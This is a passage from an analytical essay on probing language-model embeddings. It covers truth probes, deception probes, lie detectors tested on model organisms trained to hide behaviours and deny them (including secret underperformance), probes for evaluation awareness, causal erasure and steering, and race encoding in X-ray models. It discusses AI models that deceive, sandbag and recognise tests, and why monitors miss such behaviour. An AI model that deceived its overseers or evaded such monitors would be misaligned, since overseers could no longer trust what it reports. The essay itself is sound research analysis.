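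The theorems don't show that a linear probe on real embeddings can compute these functions. If a random word added the same vector to both versions of a question, a linear probe would give both the same probability and could not reach a low loss. The probe can recover the word only if the embeddings contain an interaction between the word and the answer, like the 2ab term in the earlier encoder. Only an experiment can show whether language models produce strong enough interactions.

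Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted the sentiment well without the added words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were included. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

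In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly assigned opinion of the review from a character called Alice. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. They may not have found a representation of her beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end.

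In another prompt, the task was to identify a text's topic. The prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the test item, but its examples showed her answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers for companies and were correct on everything else. The other unsupervised methods mostly identified the correct topic.

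Supervised logistic regression worked well in all of these experiments, which suggests the true answer was still decodable but less prominent than the distractor. CCS also agreed with principal component analysis, which does not use logical consistency, more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, so its successes probably come more from the contrast pairs than from the consistency loss.

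*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that a method without human labels matches or exceeds human supervision on a variety of tasks. That is useful for training a model, but getting the right answers on questions people can check doesn't show what the method would find on questions they can't.

### What happens when a statement contains "not"

Labels remove the most obvious distractors but not the ones that accompany truth in the labelled data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this by adding negation. They trained small neural networks on embeddings from LLaMA-30B, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested them on a subject left out of training. The table gives accuracy at three late layers:

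| Test subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Accuracy stayed low in the last column, even though its training data also included negated statements about the other subject and the original form of the test statements.

A probe unaffected by the word "not" would classify "the earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true, and would score about 18% on the negated facts. The real probes scored above that but below chance, so they responded to a feature whose relation to truth often reverses when a sentence contains "not". Testing on a new subject had not revealed this, because nearly all the original statements in every subject were affirmative.

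Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on pairs of statements and their negations. The loss was close to zero, at 0.003 to 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect which statement contained the negation. Subtracting the average of each group, statements and negations, should have prevented a linear probe from detecting this, but these probes had a hidden layer and could use other differences between the groups.

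They argue on conceptual grounds that better data won't fully solve the problem. People can label only statements they are sure are true or false, and among those statements truth coincides with many other properties. A probe could detect "true and easy to verify online", "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by scientists" and score as well as one that detects truth. The two probes would give different answers only on statements nobody can label, which are the ones people most want to use a probe on.

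Logical consistency doesn't distinguish truth from properties such as "true and has P", where P is any property. The probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, is also 1. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs, and argue that a representation would count as a belief only if the model also used it.

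### Separating truth from likely text

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with cleaner data. They wrote short statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and kept to facts the models were very likely to know. For false city statements, they sampled each wrong country as often as it appeared in the true statements, so that statements ending in "China" were not disproportionately true. They also made a negated version of each set, and paired "larger than" statements about numbers with "smaller than" statements.

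The negated sets help separate a statement's truth from how likely its text is. For LLaMA-2-70B, truth and log probability correlated at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations, so a probe could do well on either set by detecting likely text. The correlations were −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. For instance, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.

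Training probes on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on the number comparisons scored over 95% on the Spanish translations. That score could still reflect likelihood, because likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 on the translations. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text whose last token was either the most likely one or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tend to be false. The models therefore linearly represent something besides the probability of text that helps to predict truth.

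The direction a probe finds also depends on the model and the layer. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was roughly opposite to the direction for the negated statements. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and aligned in still later ones. This is probably because early layers represent how closely two names are associated, as with "Beijing" and "China", and later layers represent something more like truth. In number comparisons, statements using "larger" and "smaller" had opposite directions in this model but shared a direction in the largest one.

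*Truth is universal* describes a classifier that addresses earlier probes' failure on negations, at least for simple statements, and distinguishes true from false ones with 94% accuracy. A conceptual objection remains, because Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Sorting every statement into true or false may also be a mistake, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* adds a class for statements that are neither.

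### Deception probes in new settings

A probe for truth does not necessarily detect deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Many recent studies therefore try to detect the intention to deceive.

The Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, is a widely copied design. The researcher instructs the model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. In both cases, the researcher supplies the start of the same factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the", as the model's reply, then trains the probe to tell which instruction the model received. Cutting the statement short keeps the probe from learning whether the statement is true.

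This design fully balances the content of the reply, but every "deceptive" example still comes with an instruction to play a deceptive character. The probe could be detecting pretence, or just this kind of instruction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, note that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts.

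Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than particular content. The result is evidence against the probes detecting content, but we would also expect it if each probe detected the role described in its own instructions. The probes transferred unevenly to ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. With the standard instructions, AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a lie, but 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it knew.

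The average over the ten sets was 0.689. The best single probe raised it to 0.721, and choosing a probe for each set from those based on instructions about specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each probe by its score on the test data. Probes trained and tested on the same set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the embeddings separate deceptive from honest replies within a set, but what separates them differs between sets.

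A probe that works on new subjects may still not detect deception in general. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model using lies about 12 geographical facts, and the probe then perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. Because the lies followed the same template in every subject, *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template, and suggests training on one format of deception and testing on another.

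Other work tries to improve transfer by restricting the probe's input. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports better results across datasets when probes receive only the main directions in which embeddings vary between roles. This may remove some irrelevant variation, but it keeps the variation between roles, which shouldn't affect a deception probe either.

### Lies that come from training

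The lies that matter most for safety would come from a model's training, not from an instruction in the prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on both kinds. For prompted lies, they instructed models to answer trivia questions wrongly, keeping only questions the model got right under a neutral prompt. For trained lies, they built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour. One always assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender, and another secretly underperformed on maths questions in English.

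A model that denies a hidden behaviour is lying only if it represents the denial as false. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such a representation in most of the earlier model organisms they surveyed. For their own model organisms, they required the written reasoning to state the hidden belief and checked that the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, a model that assumes the user is a woman might choose feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French. On such tests, the two versions of the gender models acted on the assumed gender in 60% and 78% of cases.

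The "did you lie?" probe in the table is their own design. It asks the model whether its last message was a lie and reads the embedding at the yes-or-no answer. The last detector isn't a probe on embeddings and uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. The table gives medians:

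| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still scored many trained lies higher than honest replies, but its cut-off, set to flag 1% of ordinary text, no longer suited these replies. Cut-offs can also be unreliable when the setting stays the same. Cooney and colleagues found that the original code for the Apollo probe set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores a whole reply by averaging over its tokens. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

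To see whether training or the type of lie caused the drop, they instructed an ordinary model to show the gender behaviour. The Apollo probe was still at chance, so it doesn't generalise to this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so its failure on the trained version probably comes from the training.

That comparison also helps rule out the possibility that the probe only reads the model's "yes". In the probe's training data, a "yes" always followed a lie, because Cooney and colleagues had discarded false confessions. Half of the prompts for trivia lies didn't tell the model to keep lying when challenged. If the model confessed in all of those cases, a probe that only read the "yes" would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.75. But the probe still worked when the gender instructions told the model to keep up its denial, so it presumably detects more than the answer.

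A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies. This score partly reflects how the test was built, since the researchers kept only lies that the reasoning revealed. Researchers can verify a hidden belief only if they already have some way to detect it, so every test of this sort leaves out the lies that no known method can find.

Poor labels can also distort the scores. Another dataset pressured models to answer dangerous questions wrongly. Cooney and colleagues used a model to recheck its answer key for Llama 3.3 70B, and the results contradicted 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and got wrong something it otherwise gets right. Every reply labelled a lie therefore follows an instruction to deceive,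 and the study also scores its probes on three other types of lie.

### Test awareness or test format

If a model can recognise a test, its behaviour in the test may not show how it behaves with real users. Researchers have looked for this ability by training probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. The two kinds of prompt differ in much more than purpose, since benchmark questions often have lettered options and a rigid layout.

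Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B and prompts that combined each purpose (test or real use) with each format (structured or casual). The structured test prompts came from three benchmarks of exam questions and maths problems. The casual user prompts were the opening messages of real chats in the ShareGPT collection, matched to the benchmarks in length. For the structured user prompts, a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote some of these messages as benchmark questions. The casual test prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogue comprehension.

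The standard probe trained only on structured tests and casual user prompts. The paired probe trained on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

| Probe | Structured test | Casual test | Casual user prompt | Structured user prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe detects benchmark format. Machine rewriting doesn't explain the 94.5% figure for multiple-choice rewrites, because when DeepSeek rewrote the same user messages in an academic tone without changing the layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. These academic rewrites serve as a control, like Klein's placebo edits. Some rewrites had accidentally included answers, and the multiple-choice figure was only 55% to 70% before Devbunova removed them.

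*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids the format problem with 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic. Each pair presents the same task, once as a user's request and once as a test. This is a much better contrast, though a probe built on it could still respond to words such as "benchmark" and miss a test that isn't labeled as one.

AI companies now use such methods in their safety reports, as Anthropic did in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the company examined the model's embeddings for signs that it recognised a test without saying so, and studied the effect of suppressing those representations. Suppression can show that a representation affects behaviour, but controls like Devbunova's are needed to determine whether it represents being tested or only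 the look of a test.

### The case for an impure monitor

A monitor can be useful without isolating deception. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors can be one of many auditing tools, from a "strong hope", that they can support claims such as being 95% sure that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They think the weak hope is plausible and the strong hope is well out of reach. For the weak hope, a probe that detects general misbehaviour may be just as good as one that detects lying, since the aim is to prevent harm. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe for it.

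Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a probe catches 73% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags about 11 replies in every 1,000, and only about one flag in 15 is a real lie. A reviewer who reads only the flagged replies finds nearly three quarters of the lies while reading about 1% of the text. But the absence of flags is only weak evidence that a particular model doesn't lie, because the probe misses more than a quarter of lies even in the setting where it was tested.

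The argument holds only while the nuisance accompanies the behaviour. A probe that detects role-play will raise false alarms when more users ask for fiction, and a test-awareness probe that detects format will fail when a benchmark looks like ordinary work. Anyone running an impure monitor therefore needs to know roughly what it responds to, and to remeasure its errors when the traffic or the model changes.

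### A worked audit

Devbunova's paired probe makes a good case for an audit, because it looks like a repaired version of a faulty one. The paper concludes that the probe "successfully learns the underlying concept". The audit starts by asking which properties still predict the label after pairing:

| Nuisance | Does it still predict the label? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Much less | Only 7.2% of structured user prompts classified as tests |
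| Source of the text | Yes, perfectly | All user prompts come from ShareGPT, and no test prompts do |
| Machine rewriting | Yes, among structured prompts | DeepSeek rewrote the user prompts but not the benchmark questions |
| Length | Partly, among casual prompts | The MuTual lines are shorter |

The probe could therefore have learned to recognise ShareGPT messages, including rewritten ones. The high scores don't rule this out, because the held-out prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

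The score of 100% on casual tests is suspicious because an opening line from a dialogue, without the question that follows it in the benchmark, contains little or nothing to show that it belongs to a test. A probe that really detected the purpose of a prompt should have difficulty classifying these lines. Devbunova describes the lines as an approximation, but they provide half the evidence that the probe generalises across formats.

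Devbunova also ran the probe on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections made for testing whether models refuse harmful requests, and it classified none of them as tests. The probe has therefore yet to identify a test from a source outside its training data. This doesn't prove that the probe is wrong, because a harmful request may look the same whether it comes from a tester or a criminal.

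An easy next step would be to train a classifier on word counts alone. If it separated the four groups as well as the probe does, the probe's scores would not be evidence that the language model had inferred anything about its situation. A stronger test would take new user prompts and new test questions from several sources, rewrite them all in the same way, and hold out whole sources from training. The best test would keep each task fixed and change only the cues to its purpose, using different cues for training and testing.

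So far, the paired probe shows that Llama's embeddings distinguish these collections of prompts even when the format varies. The evidence for the finding about the standard probe is stronger, because changing the format of the same messages flipped their classification.

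## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even if Devbunova's paired probe passed a full audit, Llama might still treat tests and real requests the same way. To find out, researchers have to change the embeddings and check whether the output changes.

### How information can be decodable and idle

A network might answer a yes-or-no question by taking a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in its last embedding. The answer then depends on only one direction in the embedding space. A probe can decode whatever the 767 directions perpendicular to it contain, but none of that information affects the answer.

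Training puts little pressure on a network to remove harmless information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested how much of it remains. They took MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that Kumar and colleagues also used, and kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network judge whether one sentence contradicts the other. They made two similar sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. Then they trained sentence encoders on each restricted set and on equally large samples of the whole collection, and probed all the encoders for the property that the restricted set held constant.

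For one encoder design, the probe for tense scored 82.9% when tense had varied in the encoder's training data and 82.8% when it had not. Across four designs and three properties, the two scores never differed by more than 2.6 points, and chance was 50%. Memorised words can't explain this, because the words that carried the property differed between the probes' training and test sentences. The parser that sorted the sentences made some mistakes, so the data meant to exclude present-tense verbs probably contained a few, but that is unlikely to explain such small differences.

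Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. Starting from random vectors cut the accuracy for tense from 82% to 61% in the same design. But the score was above chance, and varying tense in training still made almost no difference to it.

Ravichander and colleagues trained a network on an artificial task, comparing the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the task didn't depend on the letter. Smaller networks kept less of this information but did the task equally well.

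These experiments show that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence about whether the task required the property. They leave open whether an encoder trained on ordinary text ignores tense, and settling that requires an intervention.

### Erasing a property and watching the output

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from BERT's embeddings by iterative nullspace projection. They trained a probe to predict a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new probe scored within a point of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the projected embeddings to the rest of the model and counted the words it still predicted correctly.

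Losing hundreds of directions would harm almost any model, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal. The table gives results for its last layer:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct, random directions removed | Words correct, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
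| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The largest drop is poor evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Erasing them meant removing 738 of the embedding's 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word before having the model predict it, the procedure called for removing 820 directions, more than the embedding has. BERT then scored 4.7% after both targeted and random removal.

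The result for the 12 part-of-speech tags is much more convincing, because random removal lowered accuracy by 4 points and removing the property lowered it by 32. When words were hidden, accuracy fell most on function words. It fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, compared with 43% to 34% on nouns, and BERT replaced words such as "and" with words such as "rotate".

Probes could decode phrase boundaries, but the model did not use them. The probes scored clearly above the 59% that always guessing the most common label would achieve, yet erasing the boundary information did not hurt the model's performance.

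This applies only to the last layer. When the words were hidden, erasing phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers did make BERT slightly worse at predicting words. Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier one has lost. When BERT could see the words, erasing the 12-tag information from one of the first seven layers lowered the scores of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. A model may therefore still use a property that a researcher has linearly erased.

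### When erasing size damages colour

Erasure also gives the wrong answer if the probe's direction includes a nuisance feature. In the noisy two-axis embedding from earlier, size and colour agree in 90% of pictures, and the contaminated probe has weights (2, 1.6). If the network's output depends only on the colour axis and names the colour correctly 84% of the time, projecting out the probe's direction lowers that accuracy to 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the network uses size. Kumar, Tan and Sharma produced the same mistake in real classifiers.

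The random-direction control doesn't catch this false result, because it only tests whether the damage comes from losing dimensions in general. In a 768-dimensional embedding, a random direction has almost no overlap with colour, so removing it changes nothing and the false result looks valid.

Elazar and colleagues used another control for correlated properties. They gave the model the true label of the erased property, retrained its output layer, and took a recovery in performance as evidence that the loss of that property accounted for the damage. This control also fails in the two-axis example, where an output layer given the true size can predict the colour with 90% accuracy, better than the original 84%.

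Finding the direction in balanced data solves the problem in this example. The probe's weights are then (1, 0), and erasing that direction leaves the colour reading intact. Where balanced data aren't available, a probe trained with the nuisance erased is a reasonable substitute. Erasing the nuisance on its own and comparing the effect with that of erasing the probe's direction also helps.

### Erasure in closed form

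*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with one formula, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes as

r(e) = e − Σ^½ P Σ^(+½) (e − μ),

where e is the embedding, μ is the average embedding, Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings and Σ^(+½) is the matrix that whitens them. Working from the right, the formula centres the embedding, whitens it, uses the projection P to keep only the part that covaries with the concept, and undoes the whitening. It then subtracts the result from e. Of all the linear edits that leave no covariance with the concept, this one changes the embeddings least on average.

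For a concept with two values, P keeps at most one direction. For the 41 grammatical relations, it would keep at most 40, compared with the 738 that iterative projection removed. This makes amnesic probing much easier to interpret. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the methods in three cases. Removing random directions did more damage than iterative projection in two of them, but never more than LEACE or Mean Projection. These two newer methods gave very similar results, and the paper recommends starting with Mean Projection because it requires less computation.

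A researcher who uses AUROC to check the erasure may still see some signal. LEACE gives the two groups the same average embedding, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 for every linear score.

LEACE doesn't solve the correlation problem either. On the unbalanced red and blue shapes, it distorts the colour reading just as projection does, and the accuracy of the network that uses only colour again falls to 60%.

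### Swapping a value instead of deleting it

A researcher can also change a property to another value. Steering does this by adding a multiple of a direction v to the embedding:

e′ = e + αv.

A nuisance in v spoils the result in much the same way. Steering along (2, 1.6) changes colour by 1.6 for every 2 units of size, so a network that ignores size will still respond to the change in colour. The usual control, a random vector of the same length, is again weak because it hardly changes either property. A better control is the difference between the embeddings of two pictures that show shapes of the same size, because real embeddings vary in that direction. Steering along the nuisance's own direction should also be a control.

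Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well such edits work. BERT had to choose the verb in sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The target was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the nuisance was the number of the nearer noun ("keys"). They trained separate validation probes for the two properties on data in which the properties were independent, and used them to give each edit two scores:

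- Completeness is how close the target's validation probe comes to the intended result. After a swap, it should be certain of the new value. After a removal, it should give singular and plural equal probability.
- Preservation is how little the nuisance's validation probe changes. Canby and colleagues call this selectivity, but it has nothing to do with control tasks.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Doing nothing at all would give perfect preservation, so Canby and colleagues combine the scores in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability. These are the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

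| Method | Type | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

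AlterRep pushes each embedding to the other side of the probes' boundaries. The nonlinear swaps train a probe with a hidden layer, then make small changes to the embedding until that probe predicts the new value. RLACE searches for the projection that best stops a linear probe from recovering the property.

No method did well on both scores. Making an edit stronger eventually damaged the nuisance without changing the target any further. This matters because, as Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, it is hard to tell after a powerful edit whether the model's behaviour changed because of the target or because of the collateral damage. The nonlinear swaps were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

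BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. At most intervention strengths, AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time. This is strong evidence that BERT's choice depends on the directions that AlterRep changes. However, the swap also altered the reading for the nearer noun, and that change may have caused part of the effect.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its own method had perfect completeness and was usually the most reliable of the four compared. But the scores also depend on probes, so they measure what a probe can detect after an edit, which may differ from what the model's next layer uses.

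### Features that look separate until someone moves them

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) checked several concepts at once, whereas Canby and colleagues checked a single nuisance. Mueller, Lee and colleagues generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and used sparse autoencoders to break the embeddings of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B into features. The concepts looked well separated on the usual correlational measures. Most features predicted only one concept, though each concept was spread over about ten features.

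Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "past tense", set it to five times its highest normal value, and used probes on the last layer to measure the effect on every concept. The intended concept changed as expected, but so did many others. They divided each feature's effect on its own concept value by the sum of its effects on the values of the other concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in training. Each sum covered seven to nine values, so a ratio of 0.25 means that a feature changed each of them, on average, about half as much as its target.

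Steering two of the features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the features did not interact. Mueller and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the features control separate concepts, because two features can each change both sentiment and tense and still have additive effects.

### Embeddings that no input produces

Setting a feature to five times its maximum may put the model in a state it never reaches on real inputs. Suppose real pictures give size readings between −2 and 2, and a later unit switches on only above 3. A large steering step will switch on that unit and change the output, even though size never has this effect on a real picture.

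Erasure can have the same problem. It can leave a representation of a shape that is neither large nor small, or of a noun that is neither singular nor plural. Canby and colleagues think this explains why removal scored so badly. AlterRep used the same classifiers as iterative nullspace projection but was far more complete, presumably because "boys" is a real alternative to "boy", while no English noun lacks number. The validation probes were not trained on embeddings with number removed, so their predictions on such embeddings may mean little. The low scores could therefore be due as much to the measure as to the removal.

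Interchange interventions reduce the problem. The researcher runs the model on "The boys with the keys" and copies the part of the embedding that represents number into the run on "The boy with the keys". That part then has a value the model itself produced, although its combination with the rest of the embedding may still be new. The method needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the target concept, which are often hard to find. With such pairs, the researcher can also check whether editing the embedding changes the verb in the same way as editing the sentence. Steering results are more useful if they include the smallest step that changes the output and whether the embedding stays within the range of real ones after that step.

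### Tracing a probe's score to its sources

Another approach is to trace what inside the model produces the probe's score. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced the main nonlinear step in each layer with a sparse set of features that approximates it. Because the remaining connections are linear, the researchers could add up each feature's contribution to the score on a given prompt.

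In Gemma-2-2B, some of the most important features had little to do with the concept being probed. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active for positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detects the type of text. A leading feature for the truthfulness probe responded to place names, and another to personal names and academic institutions. The reasoning probe used a feature for comparisons such as "formal or casual". This method can suggest nuisances that nobody has named yet, which edits and balancing cannot do. Researchers can then test those nuisances with edits.

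Palit and colleagues also traced which features produced the model's next word. Deleting the features that mattered only for the probe lowered the average toxicity score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. When they instead deleted the features that mattered only for the next word, the word changed every time, but the average toxicity score fell only to 102. They conclude that a model uses separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce its output.

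That conclusion is too strong. The researchers chose each set because it mattered for one outcome and not the other, which partly guarantees a clean split. Many features mattered for both, and deleting those lowered the toxicity score to 37 and changed the next word in 38% of cases. For truthfulness, deleting the shared features changed the next word in 67% of cases. A concept may also affect words later in the reply, which the test did not cover. The experiment does show that much of what drives a probe's score can have little or no effect on the next word.

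### The dispute over race in chest X-rays

Whether a model uses the information a probe can decode became a practical question in medicine when Gichoya and colleagues found that neural networks could recognise a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists apparently cannot do. They could also predict race by training a new output layer on the embeddings of networks trained only to detect disease. They concluded that there was a risk that such models would use race in their diagnoses.

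Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, objected that the new output layer has its own weights. Suppose the disease score is the sum of two features and the race score is their difference. Both scores depend on both features, but raising one feature and lowering the other by the same amount changes only the race score. Glocker and colleagues compared the retraining test to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

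Glocker and colleagues looked for other evidence in two large American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. At a cut-off meant to give 20% false positives overall, the models wrongly cleared 23% of scans from Black patients with findings in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. When the researchers resampled the test sets to balance race, age and disease rates, these figures fell to 20% and 21%. Much of the disparity therefore came from the composition of the test sets. Some remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the balanced CheXpert set, the model detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

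The researchers also trained networks to predict disease, sex and race together, and checked whether the embeddings varied with race in the same directions as with disease. None of these tests changed an embedding, so they could make it more or less plausible that a model used race, but could not establish it. A model's error rates can be equal or unequal across racial groups whether or not it uses race.

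Other researchers continued to link encoding with unfairness. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures the correlation between how strongly models encode an attribute and how unfair their predictions are. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* states that encoding such attributes leads to fairness gaps.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers for ten findings on embeddings from six encoders. They then subtracted the part of each embedding that a regression on a patient attribute could predict, and retrained the classifiers. This form of erasure is almost the same as a version of LEACE for cases where the researcher knows every label.

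| Attribute | AUROC for decoding the attribute | Loss of AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

How well a probe could decode an attribute was a poor predictor of the loss, and the strength of the attribute's association with the finding was a much better one. Erasing race also barely changed the AUROC gap between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070.

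These results show that a linear classifier can do nearly as well without linear information about race. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifiers after the erasure, so the results don't show that the original ones didn't use race. To test that, they would have had to keep the original weights and change only the embeddings. A nonlinear classifier could still recover race after the erasure, with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of this information may have leaked in through the subtraction, which used each patient's true label. When they erased the attributes nonlinearly, with random directions as a control, sex and race still mattered least of the five attributes they tested.

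### Does a representation have to be used?

Some researchers hold that a network represents a property only if the property affects what the network does. Levinstein and Herrmann set the same condition for calling a representation a belief. The best argument for this view is that decodability is too weak a test, since probes can often decode properties from the outputs of random encoders and even from raw pixels.

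Others think decodability matters whether or not the model uses the information. Ravichander and colleagues, who did much to discredit probes as evidence of use, still recommend them for finding out what information later users could recover from an embedding. A hospital that shares X-ray embeddings should care whether race can be recovered from them, even if its own disease classifier ignores race. Similarly, a monitor that only has to flag false reports needs the relevant information to be decodable, even if the model doesn't use it.

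This second view seems right, as long as nobody uses a probe's score to explain behaviour. If "represents" required use, whether a model represents a property would also depend on the experiment. An intervention tests only one layer, one kind of output and one set of inputs, so a null result can't show that the model never uses the property. BERT's phrase boundaries, for example, were unused in the last layer but used in some earlier ones.

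A failed probe can still provide evidence about what the model uses. If no probe of any kind can recover a property from a layer's embeddings, later layers can't recover it from them either. The failure of a linear probe doesn't show this, because the later layers are nonlinear and may recover properties that a linear probe can't.
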